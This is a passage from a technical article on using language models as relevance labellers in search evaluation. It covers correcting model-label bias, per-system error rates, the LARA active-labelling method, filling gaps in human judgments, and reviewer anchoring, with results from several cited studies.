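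By the same calculation, a labeller's bias depends on the true share of relevant passages. With these error rates, the model overstates that share when it is below 56% and understates it when it is above 56%.

But the model's error rates often change too. If the irrelevant passages in a new pool are easier to reject, specificity rises and the old correction subtracts too many false positives. If the model had marked only 15% of the new pool as relevant, the Rogan–Gladen estimate would have been an impossible −10%.

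*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) measured how much the bias in search scores varies between collections. Compared with human labels, model labels raised nDCG@10 by an average of 51% on FiQA (a set of financial questions), 43% on FinRAGBench-V, 17% on NQ and almost zero on TREC-COVID. They lowered Recall@100 by 13% to 45% on the first three collections but more than doubled it on TREC-COVID. Some of this apparent bias comes from gaps in the human labels. FinRAGBench-V lists only about 1.1 relevant items per query, so the model probably found others that people had never judged. Whatever the cause, a correction learned on one of these collections would be badly wrong on another.

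Using the same correction for two search systems is even riskier. Suppose the labeller accepts 85% of the relevant passages from both systems, but also accepts 30% of the irrelevant passages from system A and only 10% of those from system B. This could happen if A selects passages by matching query words and the labeller is easily misled by those matches.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True precision | 50% | 55% |
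| With the model's labels | 57.5% | 51.3% |
| Corrected with average error rates for both | 57.7% | 48.1% |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 50% | 55% |

The shared correction widens A's false lead from 6 points to nearly 10. It treats the difference in wrong acceptances between the two systems as a real difference in quality, then divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). A weaker labeller has a smaller J, so the formula magnifies the error more.

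Fiedler found this failure in real data, although the task was marking exam answers, not labelling passages. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09, barely better than guessing, for another's. In this test, a shared correction gave a confidently negative difference between the models when the true difference was positive. In simulations, PPI with a separate sample for each model remained reliable.

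Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each system and checking that the values are similar before applying the same correction to all of them. For search, the calibration sample should therefore include enough results from every system being compared. A result that two systems both return counts for both, which reduces the number of results people need to label.

### Sending uncertain passages to people

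The corrections described so far adjust totals and averages but don't change individual labels. To improve the labels themselves, people can review the passages that the model is most likely to have labelled wrong.

The model's own confidence is the natural guide if it is calibrated. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, people judge relevant about 80% of the passages that the model gives an 80% chance of being relevant. A simple check is to group sampled passages by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that people judge relevant. If the two differ, a fitted curve can convert the model's raw probabilities into realistic ones. Divekar and Majumder did this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve of any shape that never goes down.

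Converting the model's ratings into human acceptance rates changes which passages look doubtful. If people accept only half of the passages that the model rates at 90%, those are the ones to review, rather than those it rates at 50%.

Takehi and Sakai (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, whose co-authors include Voorhees and Soboroff, built this idea into a procedure called LARA:

1. The model gives every passage a probability for each grade.
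2. An assessor labels the passage for which the two most likely grades are closest, which for yes/no labels is the one nearest 50%.
3. A program updates the curve that converts the model's probabilities, using all the human labels so far.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Every remaining passage gets its most likely grade according to the final curve.

The model, Llama-3.1-70B, labels everything once at the start, so assessors don't have to wait for it. Takehi and Sakai tested LARA on four TREC collections by hiding most of the human labels. For two of the collections, the table gives τ between LARA's ranking of systems and the ranking based on all the human labels. The budgets are shares of the full set of labels, so 1/64 is about 1,360 labels for TREC-8 and 4,870 for the 2004 collection.

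| Method | TREC-8, 1/64 | TREC-8, 1/8 | 2004, 1/64 | 2004, 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People label the top results, no model | 0.699 | 0.913 | 0.756 | 0.898 |
| Model only | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| People label a random part, model the rest | 0.789 | 0.806 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| People label what the model is least sure of | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.951 | 0.965 |
| LARA | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.951 | 0.968 |

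On TREC-8, most of LARA's gain at the smaller budget came from converting the probabilities. Choosing uncertain passages without converting the probabilities raised τ by only 0.006. On the 2004 collection, the model alone already ranked the systems well, and LARA added almost nothing at the smaller budget. Results on TREC-7 resembled those on TREC-8, and results on TREC-COVID resembled those on the 2004 collection.

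LARA also reduced the worst errors. With the model's labels alone, one system in TREC-8 fell 99 places in a ranking of 131. With LARA, the largest fall was 50 places at the smaller budget and 18 at the larger one.

Changing the prompt helped nearly as much on TREC-8. The model alone reached a τ of 0.871 with a prompt based on Bing's, compared with 0.788 with the basic prompt. On TREC-7 the same change lowered τ from 0.861 to 0.846, so choosing the right prompt for each collection would have required some human labels.

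The table doesn't include a method that labels a random sample of the pool and uses those labels to correct the model's probabilities for the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much LARA gains from choosing which passages to label, beyond what it gains from the correction.

Sending only uncertain passages to people works poorly when the model is confidently wrong, as the small models that overrated passages were. LARA can correct this in principle, but its first human labels come from the passages the model is least certain about, so its calibration curve is probably least accurate where the model is most confident. LARA's human labels are also unsuitable for the correction formulas, which need a random sample. It is sensible to use some human labels for a random sample and the rest for passages the model is uncertain about.

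Signals from several models can also help decide which items people review. Ba and colleagues tested their risk score on three larger collections of judging tasks, again not relevance labels. If people had reviewed only the riskier half of the items, the model's verdicts in the other half would have been wrong for 6% of exam questions, 8% of checks for invented facts and 20% of preferences between chatbot answers. Across all items, the error rates were 23%, 19% and 34%. Reviewing only the risky half therefore leaves many errors, and estimating how many requires a random check of the other half.

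### Teaching the model what the assessor wants

Human labels can also improve the model's later labels directly, by showing it how the assessor interprets a query. The usual method is to put a few labelled passages in the prompt. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026), one model reads the passages that people have labelled for a query and writes a description of what counts as relevant. A second model then labels new passages using that description instead of the examples.

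The description is much shorter than several full documents, and it can state a rule that the examples only imply. Keller and colleagues' descriptions also worked better when the model writing them was given a couple of labelled passages.

Otero and Parapar had people label the top three results from every system and had Llama-3.1-8B label those ranked fourth to tenth. They then checked whether significance tests between pairs of systems had the same outcomes with the combined labels as with the full human labels. The table gives the Matthews correlation between the two sets of outcomes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

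| Labels used | 2019 track | 2020 track | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels for the top three only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Plus model labels, no examples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Plus model labels, relevant examples (best result) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Adding labels from a small model made results worse on all three collections when the prompt contained no examples. With one to three relevant examples in the prompt, the model's labels helped a lot on the two passage collections but still made results worse on TREC-8, which has long documents. Anyone using a model to extend a human-labelled set should therefore check that the extended set works better than the human labels alone.

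Otero and Parapar report that written descriptions did far better than prompts without examples and matched or beat prompts with examples. The advantage was largest on TREC-8, where a few full documents fill the prompt.

They also found that having people label the top results worked better than having them label a random-style sample of 10% of the pool. The F1 of the prompt with no examples rose too, from 0.57 to 0.76 on the 2019 track, so better examples can't be the whole reason. The two approaches leave different passages for the model to label, which probably explains part of the gap. Top results also can't replace a calibration sample, because the model's error rate on them may differ from its rate further down the list.

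### Filling gaps in human labels

Many teams already have human labels but want to test a new search system that returns passages nobody has judged. Counting these passages as irrelevant penalises the system for returning different results. A model can instead label only the unjudged passages.

Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, simulated missing labels on three Deep Learning tracks by deleting 90% of the labels above 0. They then had a model replace the deleted labels, using a prompt with two examples of each grade. The table gives τ between the system rankings from the patched labels and from the original labels.

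| Missing labels filled by | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.927 | 0.934 | 0.923 |
| Vicuña-7B, a small open model | 0.862 | 0.893 | 0.871 |
| Zeros | 0.624 | 0.720 | 0.508 |

These results make gap filling look easier than it is. The researchers deleted only passages that people had graded 1 to 3 and kept all those graded 0. The model therefore never had to label a passage that people had found irrelevant, so it could not make the most common kind of error, which is accepting an irrelevant passage. A labeller that gave every missing passage a 2 would have done reasonably well. Real gaps contain mostly irrelevant passages, and they are concentrated in the results of new and unusual systems rather than spread at random.

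The scores can also be far off even when τ is good. On the 2023 track, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 0.263 with the original human labels. With 90% of the relevant labels again missing, it scored 0.272 using GPT-3.5 Turbo's replacements and 0.155 using Vicuña's.

Mixing human and model labels can also bias a comparison between systems if the model is more lenient or stricter than people. Suppose two systems each return results that are 30% relevant by human standards, but the model would label 40% of each system's results relevant. People have labelled all of the old system's results and only half of the new one's. If the model labels the rest, the old system scores 30% and the new one 35%, only because their labels come from different sources. Counting the unlabelled results as irrelevant would be worse, since the new system would then score 15%. To correct the new system's score, people can label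 a random sample of the results the model labelled and apply PPI.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Assessors who are shown the model's label and asked to fix it may anchor on it, staying close to the answer they have already seen. Showing the label could speed up labelling, but in a calibration sample, anchoring would hide the errors that the sample is meant to measure.

Even a little anchoring to the model's labels can distort the results. Suppose the people in the worked example had seen those labels and deferred to them in one out of five cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Disagreements would fall from 20 to 16, κ would rise from 0.57 to 0.66, and the PPI estimate would move from 32% to 34%. The model would appear more accurate even though its labels were the same, and the correction would remove less of its bias.

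The most direct evidence comes from the support labels at TREC 2024. GPT-4o's label matched the assessor's 56% of the time when assessors worked from scratch, and 72% of the time when they started from GPT-4o's label and could change it. If the two sets of passages were equally difficult, seeing the label reduced disagreement by more than a third. Some of the assessors' labels may have improved as a result, because GPT-4o can pick up a detail that a person has missed. We can tell from these figures that seeing the label influences people, but not whether it makes them less accurate.

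A hybrid procedure at TREC 2025 shows why the final labels need an independent check. Arampatzis and colleagues showed reviewers each passage with a small model's label and confidence, and reviewers could confirm, correct or skip the label. They describe the result as about as consistent as human annotation, but the κ between their semi-manual submission and NIST's assessors was close to zero. The cause is unclear. Reviewers may have deferred to a poor model, but they also used a different description of the grades from the assessors, and no reviewers labelled the same passages without the model's help.

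There is less evidence on how quotations affect reviewers. In McDonnell and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw the first worker's label and excerpt still caught most wrong labels, but they were checking people's work, not a model's. A quotation could help a reviewer spot a wrong label, but it could also draw attention to one plausible sentence and away from the rest of the passage.

A team can measure both effects on its own passages by randomly assigning each passage to one of three conditions, in which the reviewer sees no model output, only the verdict, or the verdict with its quotation. Experts who haven't seen the model's answers then decide the correct labels. If reviewers who see the model's output miss more of its mistakes than those who don't, they are anchoring on it. Until a team has run this test, it is safer to collect the calibration sample blind and to show the model's answers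 only when people are correcting labels outside that sample.
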